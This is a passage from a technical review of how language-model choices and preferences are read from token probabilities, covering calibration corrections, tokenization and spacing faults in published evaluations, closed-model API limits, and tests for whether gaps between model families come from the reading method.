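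The neutral prompt is also a poor baseline for letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues used "Answer:" without the list of options, so the probability of "A" partly reflects its use as an article and other uses of the letter. When they included the options in the neutral prompt, the correction performed even worse. For models trained only to predict text, they recommend giving the question without the options and applying a correction. For models trained to follow instructions, they recommend lettered options without a correction. Most models in current preference studies are trained to follow instructions.

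### What evaluation standards use

Evaluators now choose the correction separately for each benchmark. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating language models, compares four rules for scoring answer text on 15 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It uses no correction for BoolQ and WinoGrande, divides the score by the answer's length in characters for five benchmarks including MMLU and HellaSwag, and uses PMI correction for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the same corrections for the eight benchmarks where OLMES applies one, and uncorrected scores for BLiMP.

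The best rule varied more between benchmarks than between models. Character division was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag, and PMI correction was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA. On ARC-Challenge, PMI correction was best for ten models and character division for five. Token division was best for at most one model on each of six benchmarks. The rule that Gu and colleagues chose for each benchmark scored, on average, within about one percentage point of the best rule for each model.

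The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used evaluation program, reports an uncorrected accuracy called acc and a length-normalised one called acc_norm. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe acc_norm as dividing by characters, while *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, describes it as dividing by bytes. The choice makes little difference in English and Italian, but matters for other scripts. *Evalita-LLM* also found that acc_norm was lower than acc for most models on a task whose answers differed slightly in length.

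Evaluators can't choose a correction this way in preference studies. An evaluator who tries several rules and keeps the one that yields the most plausible preferences is using their own expectations in place of correct answers.

### Contextual calibration

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed a correction for classification with a fixed set of labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. They found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often or late among the solved examples in the prompt, and labels that were common words. When sorting texts into 14 balanced categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the categories, a label's frequency on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it.

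To measure the bias, they keep the whole prompt and replace only the review with an input that should carry no information, such as "N/A". If p is the vector of renormalised label probabilities for the real input and p_cf is the vector for the empty input, the corrected scores are

q = softmax(W p + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label when the input is empty. In one prompt, with "N/A" as the empty input, the model gave Positive 61.8% and Negative 38.2%. If it then gives a review 60% for Positive and 40% for Negative, the corrected scores are 0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the choice changes to Negative. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs and raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

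The method requires a neutral input. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Replacing both the sentence and the question with "N/A" makes them identical, so the model leans towards predicting that one follows from the other. The correction then subtracts a bias that the replacement created.

Azizi and colleagues tested the correction on models that choose between named options with written definitions, measuring the baseline with the case to be decided blanked out. With meaningful option names, the correction raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 78.9% to 86.3%. Replacing the names with A and B raised it to 90.9% without any correction. For a model called VON, which reads only the definitions, the correction reduced accuracy from 85.2% to exactly 50%. Azizi and colleagues attribute this to the definitions remaining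 in the blank prompt, so that the baseline included the information VON uses to decide. A model that always picks the same option would also score 50% on these balanced questions, which suggests that the correction overwhelmed the evidence in each case.

Whether calibration is valid for preferences depends on what the evaluator blanks out. If the prompt lists two tasks under letters and the evaluator replaces both descriptions with "N/A", the baseline mainly measures bias towards a letter or position. Dividing by it is then reasonable, although swapping the labels corrects for the same bias using the real options, without a neutral input. If the evaluator keeps the tasks and blanks out the situation in which the model chooses between them, the baseline includes any general preference for one task over the other, and dividing by it would remove that preference from the score.

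### When the baseline is the preference

Evaluators can reasonably correct a factual test for how likely the model finds each answer before seeing the question, because an answer shouldn't gain credit for being likely everywhere. But in a preference study, an option that the model favours everywhere may be exactly what they want to find.

Suppose a model gives "gardening" a probability of 0.30 and "bookkeeping" 0.10 when asked what it would rather do. After the neutral prompt "This afternoon's task is", it gives them 0.06 and 0.01. PMI correction divides each word's first probability by its second, which gives 5 for gardening and 10 for bookkeeping. The model now appears to prefer bookkeeping by 2 to 1, although it would answer "gardening" three times as often. If its baseline lean towards gardening is part of its disposition, the corrected scores show the opposite of its actual preference.

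The correction measures how much the question changes each option's probability. In the extreme case, a model that favours gardening equally strongly in every context gets the same ratio for both options, and the evaluator records indifference. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe a similar problem for factual questions, where an option that answers many questions gets an artificially low score.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Suppose a second model also favours gardening by 3 to 1 after the question, but favours neither option after the neutral prompt. PMI correction leaves its preference at 3 to 1 for gardening and changes the first model's to 2 to 1 for bookkeeping. The difference comes entirely from the baselines, which depend on the evaluator's choice of neutral prompt. "I would most enjoy" already elicits a preference, so dividing by probabilities after that prompt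 would remove more of the preference being measured than dividing by probabilities after "Answer:".

However, a baseline partly reflects word frequency. Nobody would conclude from GPT-3's predictions that it likes books more than artists. "Gardening" may be more common than "bookkeeping" in the training text, and in a raw comparison this would look like a preference. In the example, the log-odds of gardening over bookkeeping are ln 6 = 1.79 at baseline and ln 3 = 1.10 after the question. If word frequency explains more than about 61% of the baseline (1.10/1.79), bookkeeping is the preferred option, and if it explains less, gardening is. Using PMI correction means assuming that word frequency explains all of the baseline, while using the uncorrected score means assuming that it explains none.

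An evaluator can try to separate preference from word frequency by asking the model which task it would rather do, then which it would rather avoid. A common word should gain from its frequency in both answers, while a preference should raise the word's odds in one and lower them in the other. As with swapped labels, half the difference between the two log-odds is then the preference. Suppose the odds of "gardening" are 3 to 1 as the task to do and 1.2 to 1 as the task to avoid, which are log-odds of 1.10 and 0.18. Half the difference is 0.46, a preference for gardening of about 1.6 to 1. The remaining 0.64 of the first log-odds comes from the wording.

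This works only if the model takes account of the reversal. Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave the same answer as before on about 80% of them. An evaluator should first check the method on pairs with an obvious answer, such as a reward and a penalty.

A second check is to describe each task in several ways, some common and some rare, and see whether the preference follows the task or the frequency of its description. A third is to list the tasks under letters, score the letters instead of the tasks' names, and repeat with the letters swapped. If gardening still wins by a similar margin, word frequency is unlikely to explain the preference. The name can still affect the choice through the prompt, for example if the model favours familiar things, but that would be part of how the model chooses. For models that can use letters, the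 letter check is simpler than estimating a baseline and leaves the model's general lean in the result.

### Adding up listed forms

Summing the probabilities of an option's listed forms directly addresses surface-form competition. It does not adjust for length or baseline, so any general bias the model has towards an option remains. The list has to cover a similar proportion of each option's probability, and each form has to mean what the evaluator assumes. If one form is the start of another, as "yes" is of "yes please", the evaluator must count their shared probability only once.

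Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 0.50 to "yes", 0.42 to "no" and 0.08 to other replies. The table shows how the result changes as the list grows.

| Forms counted | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| "_Yes" and "_No" | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| All spacings and capitalisations of "yes" and "no" | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| These and synonyms such as "sure" and "nope" | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Counting variants in spacing and capitalisation removes most of the error but still gives the wrong choice, because this model often expresses "yes" in other words. Even the longest list leaves 0.12 of the probability uncounted, which is more than the 0.06 gap between the answers, so Wiegreffe and colleagues' guarantee doesn't yet rule out a reversal.

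Longer lists can overcount an answer, because some forms also begin unrelated text. "Sure" may begin "Sure, here is a comparison of the two tasks", which isn't a "yes". If "Sure" contributes 0.07 to the total for "yes", leaving it out reduces that total to 0.40 and "no" wins by 0.01. The evaluator then has to check what follows "Sure", either by scoring a few more tokens or by sampling replies that start with it and counting how many mean "yes".

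Missed synonyms are easier to detect than wrongly included forms, because the evaluator can measure how much probability falls outside the list. A form that begins unrelated text adds that text's probability to the option's total, which makes the list seem to cover more of the model's answers than it does. It is therefore safer to start with unambiguous forms, report the probability outside the list, and add a doubtful form only after checking its continuations. The doubtful forms don't matter if the choice is the same with and without them.

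Wiegreffe and colleagues mention sampling many replies and grouping them automatically by meaning instead of using a fixed list, but they consider the resulting estimates noisy. Sampling can also help build a fixed list. An evaluator comparing models can collect the answer forms each one writes, combine them into one list, and score that list on every model. A list built from one model's replies will cover that model's answer forms better than the others'.

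## Scoring faults and practices found in evaluations and preference studies

Several published evaluation methods read the wrong token, which a correction can't fix. Guo and colleagues traced some of these errors to a single space that was missing in some cases and added in others.

### One space too few or too many

The chat templates of Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B leave out the space before the reply, so the models have to produce it themselves. On Guo and colleagues' 64 prompts asking for a forecast as one of five numbers, Mistral's most likely next token was a bare space 30 times, and Falcon's was always a space or a line break. The median option mass at this position was about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for Falcon.

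The same omission affects AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model judges which of two responses is better. AlpacaEval uses each model's own chat template, so whether its labels need a leading space depends on the model. In G-Eval, a model rates summaries, and the prompt ends with the name of the quality to rate and a colon, as in "Coherence:". G-Eval doesn't use a chat template here, so every model has to produce the space before the rating. The table shows the typical option mass over 64 questions, first with the published options and then with a space in front of each.

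| Model | AlpacaEval, published | AlpacaEval, space added | G-Eval, published | G-Eval, space added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.994 |
| Phi-3 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.017 | 0.656 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.994 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.908 |
| Falcon 7B | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.909 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.430 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.011 | 0.763 |

On AlpacaEval, adding a space before the option label corrects the measurement of Mistral's choice but makes Qwen3's unreliable. An evaluator who scores the same string on both models therefore measures one model's choice using a token it almost never produces, and renormalising the probabilities hides how unlikely that token was.

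The high figures that the space produces for every model on G-Eval are misleading. On all seven models tested, the space was a separate token, so all five ratings began with it, and the 0.994 for Qwen3 4B is the probability of a space. Scoring only the first token therefore gives every summary the same score, so Guo and colleagues could not calculate a rank correlation with human ratings for any of the 28 combinations of model and rated quality.

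Moving the space into the prompt and scoring each rating in full gave higher agreement with human ratings than G-Eval's original reading in 19 of the 28 combinations and lower agreement in nine. The change in correlation ranged from a gain of 0.22 to a loss of 0.08. The original reading's correlations with human ratings still reached 0.63, although a rating was never the most likely next token in 44,800 cases.

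### Options encoded without the prompt

Tokenizing the options alone can make the measured option mass too high or too low. On 16 of the forecasting prompts, this method gave Mistral a median option mass of 0.4545, while continuation encoding gave 3.93 × 10⁻⁶. The higher figure was the probability of a word-start marker that the tokenizer had put in front of every number.

Phi-3 had the opposite error. On all 16 prompts, its most likely next token after an answer stem began one of the five numbers, and the true option mass was 0.933. Encoding the options alone gave a mass of 1.27 × 10⁻⁸, because the evaluator then scored a word-start marker that was not needed after a space. An evaluator relying on these figures would have kept the bad reading and discarded the good one.

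Counting a shared token more than once also inflates the total probability. On Qwen3 4B, Guo and colleagues found that summing the probabilities of five options with the same first token gave 4.985, because the token's probability of 0.997 was counted five times. A total above one is easy to spot, but two options that share a token with a probability of 0.30 would give 0.60, which looks normal.

### Scoring a word when the model writes a label

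P(True), a method in the lm-polygraph software library for estimating a model's uncertainty, prompts a model to judge its own answer as "(A) True" or "(B) False" and measures the probability of the token "True". On 500 trivia questions, the most likely next token for three Qwen3 models was "(A" or "(B" in 463 to 500 cases. The combined probability of "True" and "False" had a median of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸.

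The table shows how well two scores separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Probability of "True" | "True" renormalised against "False" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.185 | 0.859 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.395 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.839 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.664 | 0.832 |

The default score suggests that Qwen3 14B can tell when it is right and that Qwen3 4B is much worse than guessing. After renormalisation, the two are about equal. Guo and colleagues explain this by splitting the default score:

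log P("True") = log M + log R

M is the total probability of the two words, and R is the share of it that goes to "True". R reflects the model's judgement of its answer, while M depends on how the model splits probability between the words and the labels, which varies from question to question. On Qwen3 4B, M varied enough to reverse the ranking.

The three Qwen3 models share a base vocabulary, so their tokenizers don't explain the false difference between them. If a similar difference appeared between Qwen and Llama, researchers could easily blame tokenization or mistake it for a difference in the models' knowledge.

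Renormalisation didn't help with the forecasts in the same study, where the models often answered the quoted multiple-choice question first.

### Six checks before using a score

Guo and colleagues recommend six checks:

1. Measure the option mass at the scored position, encoding each option as a continuation of the full prompt. If the median is below 0.5, most of the probability is on other tokens for at least half of the questions.
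2. Look at the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. If it is not an option, the model may be answering something else.
3. Let the model continue freely from the scored position, to find out what that token was the start of.
4. Confirm that the options have different first tokens after the actual prompt.
5. Inspect the last characters of the prompt once the chat template has been applied, and test whether a separator is missing.
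6. Try an answer stem, repeat the other checks with it, and compare the new score with whatever it is supposed to predict.

Option mass and the most likely token led to different conclusions in only 13 of 1,024 cases, so an evaluator who can see only the most likely token still learns most of what the option mass would show.

These checks catch readings taken at the wrong place or from the wrong token, but they can miss unequal scored shares. With tokenizer 2 from the earlier example, the model prefers X, but the evaluator leaves out half of its X answers. The option mass is 0.64, the first tokens differ, and the most likely token is Y's scored form, at 0.36. If the evaluator lets the model continue from that token, the model writes Y. The reading passes every check that applies and still gives the wrong preference. The evaluator would find the error only by adding up X's forms or by sampling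 many replies.

### How recent studies combine the forms of an answer

Studies of models' choices differ in how they handle surface forms. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study, Montero-Porras and colleagues' study of default choices, and *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) use token probabilities where possible. *System1-Arena* is a benchmark that compares 30 models on decisions such as whether a message is phishing, and it also includes subjective judgements.

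Mazeika and colleagues collected written replies instead. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, a survey of models' choices in moral scenarios.

| Study | How it reads a choice | What can still differ between tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster, open models | Adds all tokens that match each letter and swaps the labels | Probability outside the letters; matching tokens that mean something else |
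| Buchanan and Foster, closed models | Mostly counts written replies | Which replies count as a valid letter |
| Montero-Porras and colleagues | Reads the five most likely tokens and rebuilds split numbers | Which numbers fit among the five |
| Chen and colleagues, open models | Adds "Yes" to "yes" and "No" to "no"; reads choices from capital letters | Other spacings, other words, formatting marks |
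| Scherrer and colleagues | Maps written answers to actions | Which phrasings the mapping recognises |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Counts written pairwise choices in both orders | Which replies the parser recognises |

Buchanan and Foster placed the phrase "I choose Option" differently for open and closed models. For open models, the phrase began the model's reply, so the expected next token was a letter with a leading space. For closed models, it ended the user's message, and the model started a new reply. A closed model therefore had more opportunity to repeat the phrase, explain itself or decline. This matters little for comparisons among open models, but it could contribute to a difference between Llama and Claude.

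Their estimates of risk aversion are less sensitive to how the log-odds are read than their estimates of decisiveness. Risk aversion, β, is the ratio of two slopes, which measure how the log-odds respond to risk and to return. If a reading adds a constant to every log-odds gap, neither slope changes. If it shrinks every gap by the same factor, both slopes shrink and their ratio stays the same, but decisiveness, κ, shrinks because it measures how strongly the log-odds respond to the options. A difference in κ between two families is therefore weaker evidence about the models than a difference in β.

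Montero-Porras and colleagues measured the pull of a default, which is how much a number's probability rises when it is filled in as the default. If the measurement captures only half of each number's probability, a real pull of 0.50 appears as 0.25. Their rule of excluding cases where the valid answers' total probability is below 0.90 limits this error. In the remaining cases, each probability can be too low by at most 0.10, so the pull can be wrong by at most 0.10 in either direction.

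The rule's weakness is that the tokenizer affects which cases remain. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.25 to 10, 0.20 to 15, 0.15 each to 18 and 20, 0.13 to 25 and 0.12 to 30. If every number is one token, the top five total 0.88 and the case fails. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the first digit is 1, 2 or 3, and all three fit among the top five. One reply that begins with "1" then gives the probabilities of 10, 15 and 18, which total 0.60. Further runs for "2" and "3" bring the total to 1.00, and the case passes.

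The preferences are identical in all three situations. Models that put most of their probability on one number pass with any tokenizer, so the rule mostly removes cases where the probability is spread over several numbers. A default might have the most influence in those cases.

Chen and colleagues account for capitalisation in yes/no questions but not for forms with a leading space. This omission should matter little when the chat template ends in a line break, as Qwen's does. With a template like Mistral's, the leading-space forms could hold most of the probability. The study records the label mass, which would reveal this problem.

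For questions with more than 26 options, it uses numbered labels such as "001" and "151". Because all the labels have three digits, none is the beginning of another, so they don't need closing brackets.

Even when an evaluation counts every tokenized form of an answer, the resulting probabilities may not be comparable between models as measures of preference strength. Chen and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, although only 73.9% of its answers were right. Some models give more extreme probabilities than others, so if one model gives gardening a probability of 99.9% and another gives it 80%, the first doesn't necessarily have the stronger preference.

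Scherrer and colleagues define the probability of an action as the total probability of every string that expresses it. This is the quantity T used earlier, and in principle it doesn't depend on the tokenizer. They estimate it by sampling answers and mapping each to an action, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the mapping. If one model family writes "I would tell her" and another writes "Option A", the mapping has to recognise both equally well.

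In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the model's replies are easier to map to choices because it picks between two labelled outcomes. The main remaining problem is that the model may favour a label regardless of the outcome attached to it, which can look like indifference between the outcomes.

### What closed models return

For closed models, the developer decides which probabilities an evaluator can see. The table lists what recent studies obtained.

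| Interface | What the researchers received |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Text only |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, June 2026 | Log-probabilities for the first token |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 and three GPT-5.4 models | The five most likely tokens at each position, with reasoning turned off |
| OpenAI Decisions API, October 2026 | A probability for each option that the evaluator lists |

The studies disagree about whether OpenAI's interface exposes log-probabilities. Buchanan and Foster, who tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, write that it does not, but Montero-Porras and colleagues obtained them from the newer models. They requested five, though OpenAI may allow more. Access may depend on the model, the settings or the route a request takes, so evaluators should send a test request before designing a study that relies on log-probabilities.

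A list of the five most likely tokens can be too short even for two options, because different forms of one answer can take up several places. Suppose the list contains "A" at 0.70, "_A" at 0.10, "The" at 0.06, "I" at 0.05 and "Option" at 0.04. These add up to 0.95, so all forms of B together have at most 0.05. Among replies that begin with a label, A is therefore ahead by at least 16 to 1, but the evaluator can't tell whether the odds are 16 to 1 or 1,000 to 1. Replies that begin with "The", "I" or "Option", which have a total probability of 0.15, could also give either answer.

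If a parser reads the wrong token position, it may not find the labels at all. AlpacaEval's published parser looks for its labels among the top five tokens, and Guo and colleagues found that with Mistral and Falcon, neither label appeared there on any of the 64 questions.

The Decisions API avoids these difficulties by returning a distribution over the options. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, which is also available through OpenAI's ordinary text interface, so Chen and colleagues could compare two ways of questioning the same model. In the text version, GPT-6 Luna wrote its probabilities as numbers in a structured reply, and the researchers scaled them to add up to one.

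Overall accuracy was similar, at 68.6% through the Decisions API and 71.2% through text. The two were within six percentage points in 12 of the 13 subject areas. The exception was subjective judgements, the area closest to preference studies, where the Decisions API scored 38.3% and text scored 69.0%. Refusals may explain some of this gap, because the study counts a refused question as wrong and the Decisions API refuses the same requests every time. A difference in tokenizers can't explain the gap if both interfaces serve the same model.

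The Decisions API also returns only the final distribution, so an evaluator can't check how much probability was on replies other than the options. Probabilities that a model writes as text may not match how often it chooses each option. For example, a model that writes "0.7" for A might choose A every time.

Sampling written replies works on every interface and counts together every form of an answer that the parser recognises. It also avoids the problem of options that share a first token, because the evaluator reads the whole answer.

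Sampling replies gives a less precise estimate. When Buchanan and Foster sampled, they took 20 to 50 replies for each set of options. With 20 replies and an even preference, the standard error is 11 percentage points. If all 20 replies name A, the true probability could still be as low as 86%, so a moderate preference and an overwhelming one can look the same. Fitting one statistical model to hundreds of questions, as Buchanan and Foster did, recovers much of the lost precision, but only if the model's formula for preferences is roughly right.

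Sampling also leaves some errors in place. The parser can mistake the article "A" for a label, or fail on one model family's formatting. Excluding invalid replies distorts the result if the model tends to reply clearly when it favors one option and evasively when it favors the other. Comparisons of dispositions based on samples still include the loss of probability that Lesci and colleagues measured for split words.

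### Testing whether a gap comes from the reading

When two model families appear to prefer different things, the evaluator can read the same answers in other ways and see whether the gap remains. Sühr and colleagues' condition for invariance, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), is hard to test across families because nobody knows whether a Llama and a Qwen model have the same trait, ξ. But the evaluator can use the method of reading the answers as the group, g, instead of the family. The trait is the same when two methods are applied to the same run of the same model, so any difference between the results comes from the method.

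Suppose an evaluator compares models X and Y on four questions, once by scoring one form of each answer and once by adding up all its forms. The table gives X's log-odds minus Y's.

| Question | One form | All forms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long or short task | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Report or spreadsheet | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Gardening or bookkeeping | −0.40 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Group or solo work | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
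| Average | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Most of the average gap comes from how the answers are read. The gap nearly disappears on the first two questions but hardly changes on the last two, so the models may differ about gardening and group work. An evaluator who looked only at the average gap of 0.05 would conclude that the models agree.

The evaluator can estimate how far chance could explain the change by using the method Guo and colleagues applied to their forecasts. They resampled the original questions thousands of times, always keeping both readings of a question together, and recalculated the difference each time. The middle 95% of these results gives an interval for the change.

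Tests for differential item functioning use a similar idea. A common model is

log-odds of "yes" = a_i × (θ − b_ig)

where θ is the respondent's trait, a_i is how strongly question i responds to the trait, and b_ig is the question's difficulty for group g. A question functions differently if b_ig varies between groups. The 2026 study of benchmark questions across languages provides a pattern to follow, with families in place of languages.

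The evaluator then needs another subscript, r, for the reading. If a question is harder for Llama to agree with than for Qwen under one reading but equally hard for both under another, the reading caused the shift. A shift that is the same under every valid reading has another cause, perhaps training or how the tokenizers split the prompt. In a regression, the three-way interaction of family, question and reading measures how much the shift depends on the reading.

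A useful set of variations would include:

- labels that aren't words, such as C and D, as well as A and B, with each pair in both orders
- answers that follow a colon and answers that start on a new line, each with the token that belongs there
- single forms, all forms added up, whole options and sampled replies
- questions worded so that "no" expresses the trait

Each reading should pass the six checks first, since a gap that appears only under a broken reading isn't evidence about the models. Changes to labels and line breaks also alter the prompt, so they can affect the answer for reasons unrelated to tokens. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that a small rewording could make one model switch from strongly following a default to almost ignoring it. The evaluator therefore needs to include rewordings that leave the answer tokens unchanged as a control. If these change the gap between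 families as much as a change of spacing does, tokenization isn't needed to explain the spacing result.

If tokenization explains the shifts, they should be large on questions whose answers the two tokenizers split differently and small where both use the same tokens. Numeric labels in Llama 3.1 can again serve as a control. Because tokenizers split rare words more often, the evaluator should compare words of similar frequency.

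The number of models limits what such a test can show. A family may contain only five or ten models, and many of them share training data, so their results are not independent. The evaluator also has to correct for testing many questions, because among 200 questions with no real difference, about ten will appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

No published study has isolated tokenizers as the cause of differential item functioning between language models, in which a question is harder for one model than for another of equal ability. Zheng and Yang found questions that favour particular model families but did not identify the cause. The TokSuite and TokEval experiments changed the tokenizer and kept the training the same, but their analyses cover accuracy and text probability, not differential item functioning.

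Researchers could make a first attempt with the released models, without training new ones. They could group the models by tokenizer, score the answer texts, and check whether the shifts on each question are larger between tokenizers than between repeated runs of the same tokenizer. TokEval includes repeated runs for several configurations. If the shifts between tokenizers are no larger, that would be evidence against the tokenizer as a cause.
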